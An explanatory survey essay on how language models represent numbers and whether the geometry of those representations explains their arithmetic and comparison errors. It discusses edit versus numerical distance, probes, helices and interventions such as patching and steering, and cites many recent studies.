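Some language models choose 685 when asked whether 685 or 791 is closer to 785, possibly because their representations of 685 and 785 are close together. Researchers often explain errors this way. Numbers are useful for testing such explanations because the right answers are beyond dispute and there are two reasonable ways to measure the distance between numbers.

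### Two distances between numbers

Numerical distance depends on size. Because people tell 10 from 20 more easily than 110 from 120, psychologists often measure it by ratio instead of by difference. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, use the formula

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (They add a tiny constant so that it also works for 0.) Edit distance ignores size and counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single digits that turn one number into the other.

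| Pair | Difference | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 785 and 791 | 6 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 785 and 685 | 100 | 0.13 | 1 |

Suppose a model confuses numbers whose representations are close together. If closeness follows numerical distance, the model should often make errors when judging which of 99 and 100 is larger, and almost never when comparing 100 and 900. If closeness follows edit distance, it should make more errors on 100 and 900 than on 99 and 100. The expected mistakes on addition problems also differ. When the correct answer is 833, 831 should be a much more likely mistake than 633 if closeness follows numerical distance, but the two should be equally likely if it follows edit distance, since each has one wrong digit.

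Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested whether numerical distance or edit distance better predicts the errors of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which fits edit distance better. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it was wrong on 6% of pairs if that was the units digit, 3% if it was the tens and 8% if it was the hundreds. Numerical distance predicts the most errors for the units and the fewest for the hundreds. Edit distance predicts equal rates, which is closer to the result. But every pair was one edit apart, so the comparison test can't show whether additional edits make numbers easier to tell apart.

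### Similarity ratings and test tubes

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some prompts they wrote the numbers in forms such as int(785) or str(785), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string of characters. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each distance accounts for, averaged over the models.

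| Prompt | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The ratings therefore mostly follow numerical distance. Edit distance contributes less, but it still contributes when the prompt labels the numbers as integers.

To see whether this mixture affects decisions, Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. Across thousands of such questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11.4% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.4%.

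These errors are weaker evidence for edit distance than they appear. The wrong tube was always the one that shared more digits with the target, so every error counted as string-like. A model that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B came close to that on five-digit numbers. A useful control would replace 685 with 692, which is slightly closer to 785 but has no digits in common with it. If a model chose 692 as often as it had chosen 685, shared digits would not explain its errors.

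The ratings also poorly predict which models make the errors. Edit distance alone accounts for 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, while Llama-3.1-70B did so about one time in nine. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well a realistic context suppresses the string-like similarity. If so, an explanation of the errors must include the mechanism behind that suppression.

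Ratings are outputs, so this part of the study uses one behaviour to predict another. For evidence from inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. One probe's predictions correlated with numerical distance at 0.92, and another's correlated with edit distance at 0.65. However, the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, after both numbers have appeared and just before the model rates them. They may therefore be detecting the upcoming rating rather than the distance between two separate number representations.

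### Cosines in place of reaction times

Earlier work looked for patterns from human behaviour in the distances between representations. People pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, as with 1 and 9 compared with 1 and 2. For the same gap, they are faster when the numbers are smaller, as with 1 and 2 compared with 8 and 9. Psychologists call these the distance effect and the size effect, and explain both by a mental number line on which larger numbers are closer together.

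Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these effects in BERT, GPT-2 and four other models, using the numbers 1 to 9. The models have no natural equivalent of reaction time, so the researchers assumed that two numbers take longer to tell apart when the cosine between their vectors is higher. A straight line then fitted the distance effect with an average R² of 0.95, and the size effect less well, at 0.65. When the researchers arranged the numbers along a single line to match the cosines as well as possible, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the logarithms of the numbers.

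The R² of 0.95 is high partly because Shah and colleagues averaged all the pairs at each distance before fitting the line. Suppose two pairs at distance 1 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, two at distance 2 have 0.8 and 0.4, and two at distance 3 have 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1. A line fitted to the six separate pairs has an R² of only 0.14. An account that fits the averages perfectly could therefore be little use for predicting which particular numbers a model will confuse.

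No model in the study compared numbers, so the results show a human-like pattern in cosines but don't show whether the models' answers follow it. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) looked at GPT-3's confidence in its answers instead. When GPT-3 was asked directly which of two numbers was larger, its confidence was too high for any distance effect to show. The effect appeared when GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals whose names were about equally common, but not when it compared the order of months or letters.

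### The gap between 9 and 10

Distances between the representations of neighbouring numbers also jump where the numbers gain a digit. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the cosine distances between activations for the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models. One formula predicted these distances from the numbers' logarithms alone, and another added a constant for pairs on opposite sides of 10. The second formula fitted better at every layer in the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers.

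The jump was much larger at 100, absent at 15 and very small at 150. Cacioli took about 22 °C as the boundary between cold and hot, but temperatures showed no jump there. Most of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but Llama 3 uses one token for each and also showed the jump, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens.

Edit distance would produce much the same pattern. Any two numbers from 4 to 9 are one edit apart, and so are any two from 10 to 19. But 60 of the 66 pairs that combine a number from 4 to 9 with one from 10 to 20 are two edits apart. There is no such change around 15, because the numbers from 11 to 19 are all one edit apart. Cacioli didn't include edit distance among the formulas, so the jump may be another result of the mixture that Marjieh and colleagues found. Writing conventions could also contribute. Many style guides have writers spell out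 numbers below ten, and some extend this to a hundred, so "9" and "10" appear in different kinds of text.

If greater distance between representations makes numbers easier to tell apart, pairs on opposite sides of 10 should be easier to compare than other pairs with the same ratio. Four of the models got at least 99.9% of the comparisons right, leaving almost no errors to explain, but they were more confident about pairs that crossed the boundary at 10. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, answered at chance and showed no difference in confidence, although the boundary explained more of the variation in its distances than in any other model's.

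### One arrangement across many tasks

A model may represent the same number differently when the task is counting, comparing or adding. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) wrote sentences that use the numbers 1 to 9 for these three tasks, and sentences about order, odd and even numbers, and primes. They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, and recorded the activations for the numbers about three-quarters of the way through each model.

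In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet the numbers kept almost the same arrangement. After Hu and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled the arrangements to match, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. (They left the tasks about odd numbers and primes out of this comparison.)

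They also report that the direction from odd to even numbers is at 89 degrees to the direction for size, almost a right angle, while the direction from primes to composites is at 69 degrees to it. We would expect something like this from the numbers alone. Between 1 and 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, so going from the centre of one group to the centre of the other doesn't change size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so going from primes to composites also increases size.

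Hu and colleagues suggest that understanding arises when a system applies different transformations to a shared structure for different tasks. But they again used cosines in place of reaction times and did not test how well the models performed any of the tasks. A structure that is the same in every task also can't explain why a model does better at one task than another.

Differences between tasks may be more useful for explaining errors. In Qwen2.5-Math, the size effect appears in the cosines for sentences about which number is bigger, but not for sentences about which is lower. If closer representations cause more errors, the model should make more errors with 8 and 9 than with 1 and 2 when naming the larger number, but not when naming the smaller. Researchers could test this on the model's answers.

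### When a distance explains an error

A plausible explanation has to say how distance becomes output. The simplest link is noise. Suppose a model places each number on a line at its logarithm, random noise with standard deviation σ shifts each position, and the model chooses the number that ends up further along. The probability of an error is then

P(error) = Φ(−|log x − log y| / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.1, the model would be wrong about 10% of the time on 10 and 12, and equally often on 100 and 120. It would be wrong 47% of the time on 99 and 100, and practically never on 100 and 900.

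*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides data for checking such a link. Llama-3-8B compared quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89% of the time when it was three times the smaller. Enough noise to cause 25% errors at a ratio of 1.05 would cause almost none at a ratio of 3, but the model still got 11% wrong, so a large part of its errors must have some other cause.

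The link between distance and behaviour also differs between models. Llama and Mistral both represented numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, but Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities and Mistral's on the difference. Both models also represented durations and lengths logarithmically, yet did no better than chance when comparing them. They may have failed because they had to convert units, since the questions could pair "1 year" with "200 days".

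A model's representations sometimes contain information that the model doesn't seem to use at all. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on the activations identified the larger number at least 93% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time. Someone who predicted the models' answers from the information in their activations would expect far too few errors.

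Predicting errors that weren't used to build an explanation tests it harder than fitting known ones. The test-tube task was a good attempt at this, since Marjieh and colleagues designed it after finding the mixture in the ratings. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific prediction in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They found that number embeddings follow a wave pattern, and trained a probe that uses it to identify each number. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. If the embeddings of these numbers cause errors because they don't fit the pattern, the model should make more mistakes on problems that contain these numbers.

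The prediction held for addition. About 4.6% of the errors involved a misread number, although only about 0.4% of the problems contained one. The problems used numbers from 1 to 499, and 4 was the only misread number in that range. The prediction failed for subtraction, where misread numbers appeared in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors. In the larger OLMo 2 13B, 41% of addition errors involved misread numbers, but this supports the prediction only if those numbers appeared in a smaller share of the problems.

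Other explanations may account for the same errors. For example, the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that carries 1 instead of 2 from the units column will answer 823. This is one edit from the correct answer, but the carrying mistake explains it without reference to distance. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studied how models from 2024 and 2025 add two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Mistakes in carrying and in lining up the columns accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

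Tokenisation affects some of these errors. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found that it added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. But separate tokens for each digit can't explain the string-like ratings, because Marjieh and colleagues used only numbers that each model represents with a single token.

Frequency in the training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Levy and Geva argue that Llama 3 8B can't have memorised the answers to its sums, because there are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose seven two-digit numbers and it gets about half of such sums right. But the frequency of individual digits could still affect its mistakes. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that models tend to produce digits that are common in their training text, especially as the first wrong digit of an answer, and that removing some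 of the neurons involved corrects some of the errors. Frequency alone doesn't explain the logarithmic arrangement, because Cacioli found no similar arrangement among nouns to which the model assigned about the same probabilities as the numbers.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the distance between numbers. In the study by Yuchi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. Cacioli's two studies used the same version of Mistral to compare ordinary numerals, and it was right 50% of the time in one and at least 99.9% in the other. Since the weights were the same, the difference must come from how the researchers asked or scored the questions.

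The distances also have to come from a layer that matters for the answer, which may not be the layer with the neatest geometry. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B, early layers mainly reflect how many digits a number has, layer 10 gives nearly exact values, and late layers are noisier. So 99 and 100 may be far apart at one layer and close together at another. Cacioli found that changing the size information in Llama at layer 5 affected its comparisons. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, such a change had hardly more effect than a random one, though the model might still use that arrangement in a way that this kind of change doesn't affect. Yuchi and colleagues found that models gave better answers when probes worked better on their first three layers, even though probes on later layers were much more accurate.

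Finally, the explanation should hold in other models. The geometry itself is fairly consistent across models. Cacioli found logarithmic arrangements in all the models tested and a jump at 10 in all six. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that similarity followed the text of numbers more closely than their value in 19 of 24 models designed to produce embeddings. The connection between geometry and errors is less consistent, as the results for GPT-4o and Mistral show. OLMo 2 32B lacks the wave pattern that Kadlčík and colleagues found in other models, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

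### Fitting the geometry after the fact

Suppose a researcher records how often a model confuses each pair of digits, then plots each digit as a point so that the pairs confused most often are closest together. If the model often confuses 3 with 8, those two points will be close. It would be circular to say that the model confuses the digits because their points are close, since the researcher used the confusions to place the points.

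A good fit wouldn't help. In nine dimensions, a researcher can arrange ten points so that the 45 distances between them come in any order, by starting with all the points equally far apart and changing each distance slightly. So for any ranking of the 45 confusion rates, even a random one, some arrangement will match it. A close fit in only two dimensions is more surprising and may reveal a useful pattern, but it still describes the errors used to produce it.

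Taking the distances from activations avoids this circularity, but a researcher who searches many layers and distance measures for the best match may still find one by chance, just as in comparisons between models. To guard against this, they can choose the layer and measure using some pairs of numbers and predict the errors on others. Predicting errors in a new task, or working out in advance which result would refute the explanation, is even better.

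### Errors and understanding

An explanation of a model's errors can be evidence of understanding because it often explains the model's successes too. If a model has trouble comparing 99 and 100 because they are close on an ordered scale, and easily tells 100 from 900 because they are far apart, the same representation of size explains both results. People are also slower to compare numbers that are close together, even though they understand numbers. Errors that become more common as the ratio between two numbers approaches 1 would be evidence that a model uses information about quantity.

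Whether errors that follow digits count against understanding depends on the task. Someone who understands addition may still forget a carry and get one digit wrong, because the written method works digit by digit, so such an error is about as likely with understanding as without it. Choosing 685 over 791 is different because the question doesn't call for column arithmetic, and someone who understood what the concentrations meant would be unlikely to choose the tube that shares more digits. If controls ruled out guessing, a consistent preference for such tubes would be evidence that the model was not treating the numbers as quantities in that situation.

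Even then, the conclusion would not cover everything the model does with numbers. The models that did badly at comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580 were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation. This suggests that their ability to compare sizes depends on how the numbers are written. That is evidence against a general understanding of size, but it is compatible with a narrower one.

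## Changing the geometry to see whether the model uses it

A model can make the errors that its geometry predicts without using that geometry, since the errors and the geometry may both come from the same regularities in its training text. To find out whether the model uses the geometry, researchers have to intervene on its activations. The output then has to change in the way the geometry predicts, because almost any large disturbance will change the output in some way.

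### Four kinds of intervention

In ablation, a researcher removes part of the model's activations, for example by setting a group of neurons to zero or by subtracting the part of every activation that lies along certain directions, and then checks whether the model can still do the task.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether it carries the information that makes the two outputs differ. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, apply it to a vision model trained to count objects. The model correctly counted the objects in a picture of two objects and in another with only one of them. Huang and Chang then reran the model on the one-object picture, but replaced the activation at an empty spot with the activation from where the second object was in the two-object picture. When they did this in an early layer,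 the answer changed from 1 to 2.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. If v is the average activation on joyful text minus the average on other text, steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers then check whether this changes the model's behaviour as the supposed meaning of v predicts.

For these methods, the researcher has to decide in advance what to remove, copy or add. Distributed alignment search instead adjusts a direction by training until patching along that direction alone changes the answers as intended. If h is the activation in the run that the researcher alters, h* is the activation in the other run, and p is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

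h′ = h + (p · (h* − h)) p

Suppose h = (1, 2), h* = (6, 2) and p = (0.6, 0.8). The difference h* − h is (5, 0), and its dot product with p is 3, so h′ = (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). The patched activation h′ has the same value along p as h* (5.2) and matches h at right angles to p. The search tests whether a small part of the activation is enough to control the answer. Like a probe, the search can overfit its examples. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) first fitted a direction to 16 examples. It worked on all 16 but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 instead.

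### Needed or enough, and for what

Ablation can show that a component is needed for a behaviour, and patching or steering can show that changing the component is enough to change the behaviour. Neither result shows that a geometry is necessary or sufficient for understanding. One model might need its circle of months to work out which month comes six months after August, but another system could get the answer by counting along a list. Changing an output by changing an internal state doesn't show understanding either, since warming a thermostat's sensor is enough to switch off the heating and nobody thinks the thermostat understands temperature.

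Ablation can also mislead researchers about which parts a behaviour needs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take several warnings from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The temporary silencing disrupts other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one, even though the bird can learn to sing without that region. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor region recovers quickly after researchers silence that half alone, because the other half restores it. Silencing both halves prevents the recovery, so someone who tested only one half at a time might wrongly conclude that the mouse needed neither.

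Language models also partly compensate for missing components, by an amount that varies from input to input. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component.

Even a clear effect doesn't show what the component does. If removing it ruins addition, it might store a number, copy the number elsewhere, or merely keep the activations at a scale that later layers can handle. Hu, Jiang and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. To identify the role, they recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then predicting where the effect of an intervention should appear and what should stay the same.

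### Adding one vector

In the word2vec experiments, researchers did the vector arithmetic themselves, after training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that language models sometimes do something similar as they run. They studied GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, each containing a feed-forward network, a block of neurons that computes a vector and adds it to the activation. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the most likely next word based on its activation at layer 18 was "Poland". The feed-forward network at layer 19 then added a vector, after which the most likely next word was "Warsaw".

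This vector might stand for Warsaw, or for the relation between a country and its capital. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues inserted it while the model processed prompts that didn't suggest capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue this pattern with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish question, the most likely next word became "Beijing".

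Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the right capital from about 10th to about 3rd place among the possible next words. The capital reached first place in 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned a strong link between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. For Armenia, the model produced Vienna. A similar vector for capitalising words put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense did so in 7.8%.

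A vector taken from a single question about Poland could hardly promote Beijing unless it carried something general about capitals. But the effect is unreliable, and it may not be due to the vector alone, since the intervention also removed what six layers would normally have added. The vectors for capitals and the past tense had weaker effects in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations, as are analogies in static embeddings.

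Merullo and colleagues obtained more selective evidence through ablation. They asked models for the colour of an object after an example that showed how to format the answer. In one version the model could copy "brown" from the prompt, and in the other it had to capitalise the word to give "Brown". Removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17% on the first version and 73% on the second. General damage to the model would have affected both versions more equally, so these networks seem to matter mainly for supplying what the prompt doesn't contain.

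Steering with emotion directions tests a vector in a similar way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used directions they had built from Claude Sonnet 4.5's own stories. They had the model choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and turned the choices into chess-style Elo ratings. Then they took half of the activities and added an emotion vector wherever the model was reading about one of them. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

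Before steering, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how closely activation along each vector correlated with the ratings. Across 35 vectors, this correlation predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85). Steering that merely disrupted the model would not produce this pattern, so the directions do influence the choices. But they may do so by changing how the model interprets the task. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" might work like describing the task as hostile, and people would avoid a hostile task too. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

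### Curves that take part in the computation

Adding a vector tests a single direction. Researchers can make more detailed predictions about a curve, because a model might move along it, rotate it or compare it with another curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. If the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, the word "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the length of the current line in characters, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

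The model's representations of character count form a twisting curve that takes up about six dimensions, although a linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

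The curve matters because a model can rotate it. An attention head is a component that compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. Some heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Suppose, to simplify, that a count of i characters lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k characters at 2k degrees. A head that turns the counts by 10 degrees before comparing them gets a cosine of

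cos(2k − 2i − 10)

This is 1 when five characters remain and 0.5 when 35 remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, their product would keep growing as the count increased, with no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the model's weights. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and the matching width had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside the head, the cosine was almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets because a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. This account goes beyond causal relevance because it specifies an operation, explains why the operation needs a curve, and predicts which outputs should get worse without it.

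Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make a comparable case for numbers. They describe the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term runs along a straight line, and each pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. Together they form a generalised helix. To add 27 and 38, a model could add their angles. On the circle with T = 10, 27 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 27 is at 97.2° and 38 is at 136.8°, which add up to 234°, the position of 65. The T = 100 circle would be enough if the positions were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the T = 10 circle, so it can determine the last digit.

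To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the one from another sum. In some runs they used the real activation, and in others only the helix they had fitted to it. For comparison, they also tried the first nine principal components, which have as many dimensions as the helix fit. The table gives the largest increase in the model's score for the other sum's answer.

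| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the original helix harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix to add. On the last three tasks, however, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations must contain something else that the model uses for these tasks.

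The account of addition is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the helices for the two numbers and the helix for their sum, but could not find the step that combines the first two into the third. A model could do this with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied. In the related Llama 3 8B and in Mistral 7B, Levy and Geva found a circle for each digit of a number, and moving a digit halfway round its circle often changed the number's value as intended.

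### Curves that the computation bypasses

Months should be an even better case for adding angles. To find the month six months after August on a circle of twelve months, we add 180° to August's position at 240°. The sum is 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of February. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle and answers such questions correctly, which suggests but doesn't establish that it finds the answers by adding angles.

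*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. To compute the sum, it uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a circle with period 12. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, describes it in *a geometric calculator*, which locates the addition in layer 18 and reports that the model uses the same mechanism to answer "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?"

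Both methods give February, so the answers alone could not have shown which one the model uses. The circle of months could not have shown this either, because word statistics are enough to produce it. The circle may still help the model recognise August or output February, but the addition does not depend on it. The shared mechanism is arguably better evidence of understanding than the circle would have been, because a model that had only memorised facts about months would not need to apply the arithmetic it uses for numbers to them.

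Hindupur and colleagues found that a model can bypass a curve even when the task is about numbers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers, which it gets right for every pair of different two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison uses their positions along a single direction. It works as follows:

1. At the position of the first number, y₁, the activation contains its size along a direction u.
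2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this size to the position of the second number, y₂, where it lies along a direction v₁. The size of the second number lies along v₂, which is almost at right angles to v₁. The pair is now a point in a plane, f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂, where f₁ and f₂ generally increase with the numbers.
3. Neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results. Their output lies along one direction, which encodes whether the first or the second number is larger.
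4. The model outputs the number at the winning position.

The model answers 60 for the pair (60, 10) and 10 for the pair (3, 10). Suppose the model runs on (3, 10) again, but the value along u at the first number is replaced with the value from the run on (60, 10). The plane then contains a point for 60 and 10, and the neurons in layers 14 and 15 mark the first position as holding the larger number. The model answers 3, because 3 is the number at that position in the prompt. It would answer 60 if it converted the stored size back into a number. This is a demanding prediction, because a model that was merely disrupted by the replacement would be unlikely to give the smaller number as the maximum.

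In 400 tests with two-digit numbers, patching along u produced the predicted answer 94% of the time. Copying the whole activation from the same place did so less than 1% of the time, or 7% if only the first digit had to be right. This is odd, because the whole activation includes the value along u.

Patching along one direction can change the output even when copying the whole activation does not. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first reflects the number, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in every normal run, but later layers would respond if it changed. Let the activation be (0, 0) in the run we alter and (1, 0) in the other. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect. Patching along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output through the second coordinate. The model never normally uses this route, but a search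 that selects directions for their effect could easily find it.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have found such a shortcut, but they have other evidence for the algorithm. The direction v₂ is the leading principal component at its layer, so they did not select it for its effect. Patching along it succeeded in 79% of tests. They also identified the head that copies the first number and 12 neurons that take part in the comparison. Holding these neurons at their original values greatly reduced the effect of patching. Whole-activation patches fail at the second number because Qwen reads numbers digit by digit and the patch also copies the last digit. For example, when they patched (71, 89) into (71, 52), the model answered 59.

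Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are enough to change the answer, since the model might have other ways to compare numbers even without the directions. They also studied only one task. A helix has a straight axis as well as circles, so a model could use the axis to compare numbers and the circles to add them.

If a model uses only part of the geometry, the overall distance between two numbers could be a poor guide to how well the model compares them. Suppose numbers lie on a helix with a radius of 5 that turns once every ten numbers and rises by 0.3 for each number. The points for 20 and 25 are on opposite sides of the helix, about 10.1 apart, while 30 is directly above 20 and only 3 away. Measured along the axis alone, 20 is closer to 25 (1.5) than to 30 (3). A researcher who explained comparison errors by overall distance would predict more confusion between 20 and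 30, but a model that uses only position along the axis would confuse 20 and 25 more often.

### Present but unused, used but hard to read

For the months and Qwen's numbers, the model uses only part of what researchers can see in its activations. Information can also be present without affecting the output at all. The vision model that Huang and Chang studied is a clear example because it counts up to ten objects perfectly and has only 12 layers. Each position in its activations corresponds to a small square of the picture, except for an extra one, the classification token, which gathers information for the final answer.

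In the last layers, linear probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the squares that contain objects, yet patching those squares no longer changed the answer, apparently because the classification token had already received the information used for the answer. Probes could already read the count from the classification token in the middle layers, but patching it there had no effect either, perhaps because later layers were still adding information to it.

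In the middle layers, by contrast, activations at the objects affected the answer even though probes were much less accurate at reading the total from them. Huang and Chang took the activation for an object from a picture with two objects and put it in the same place in a picture that contained only that object. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the number of visible objects stayed the same. These activations may carry only part of the information about the total, since patching one object from a picture of three into a picture of one raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. A probe for the complete count could miss such a partial signal.

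In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) report a wide gap between what probes can read from language models and what the models answer. They gave eight models technical drawings as text, with the shapes described by numbers, and asked how two of the shapes were related, with options including parallel, tangent and no relation. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.13 and perfect answers score 1, probes scored 0.68 to 0.73 and the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34.

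Part of this gap comes from the models' bias toward certain answers. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs, so its answers are weak evidence of what it had computed. Correcting for such biases raised the scores to between 0.14 and 0.38. The probes also scored about 0.5 on untrained copies of the same models, so some of their success comes from the input.

Interventions did not show that the models use the information. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues corrupted the activations for a shape and then restored them, but they checked whether the probe's prediction recovered, not whether the model's answer did. When they steered three models from "no relation" towards "parallel", at most 7% of the answers changed as intended, about as many as with random directions. The models might still use the relations for something else, such as predicting the next number in a drawing.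 Training three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores from 0.14 or less to between 0.64 and 0.70. The training may have taught them to report what they already represented, but, as Liang and colleagues point out, it may also have changed the representations.

A probe's direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both rankings, though chance would give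 fewer than one.

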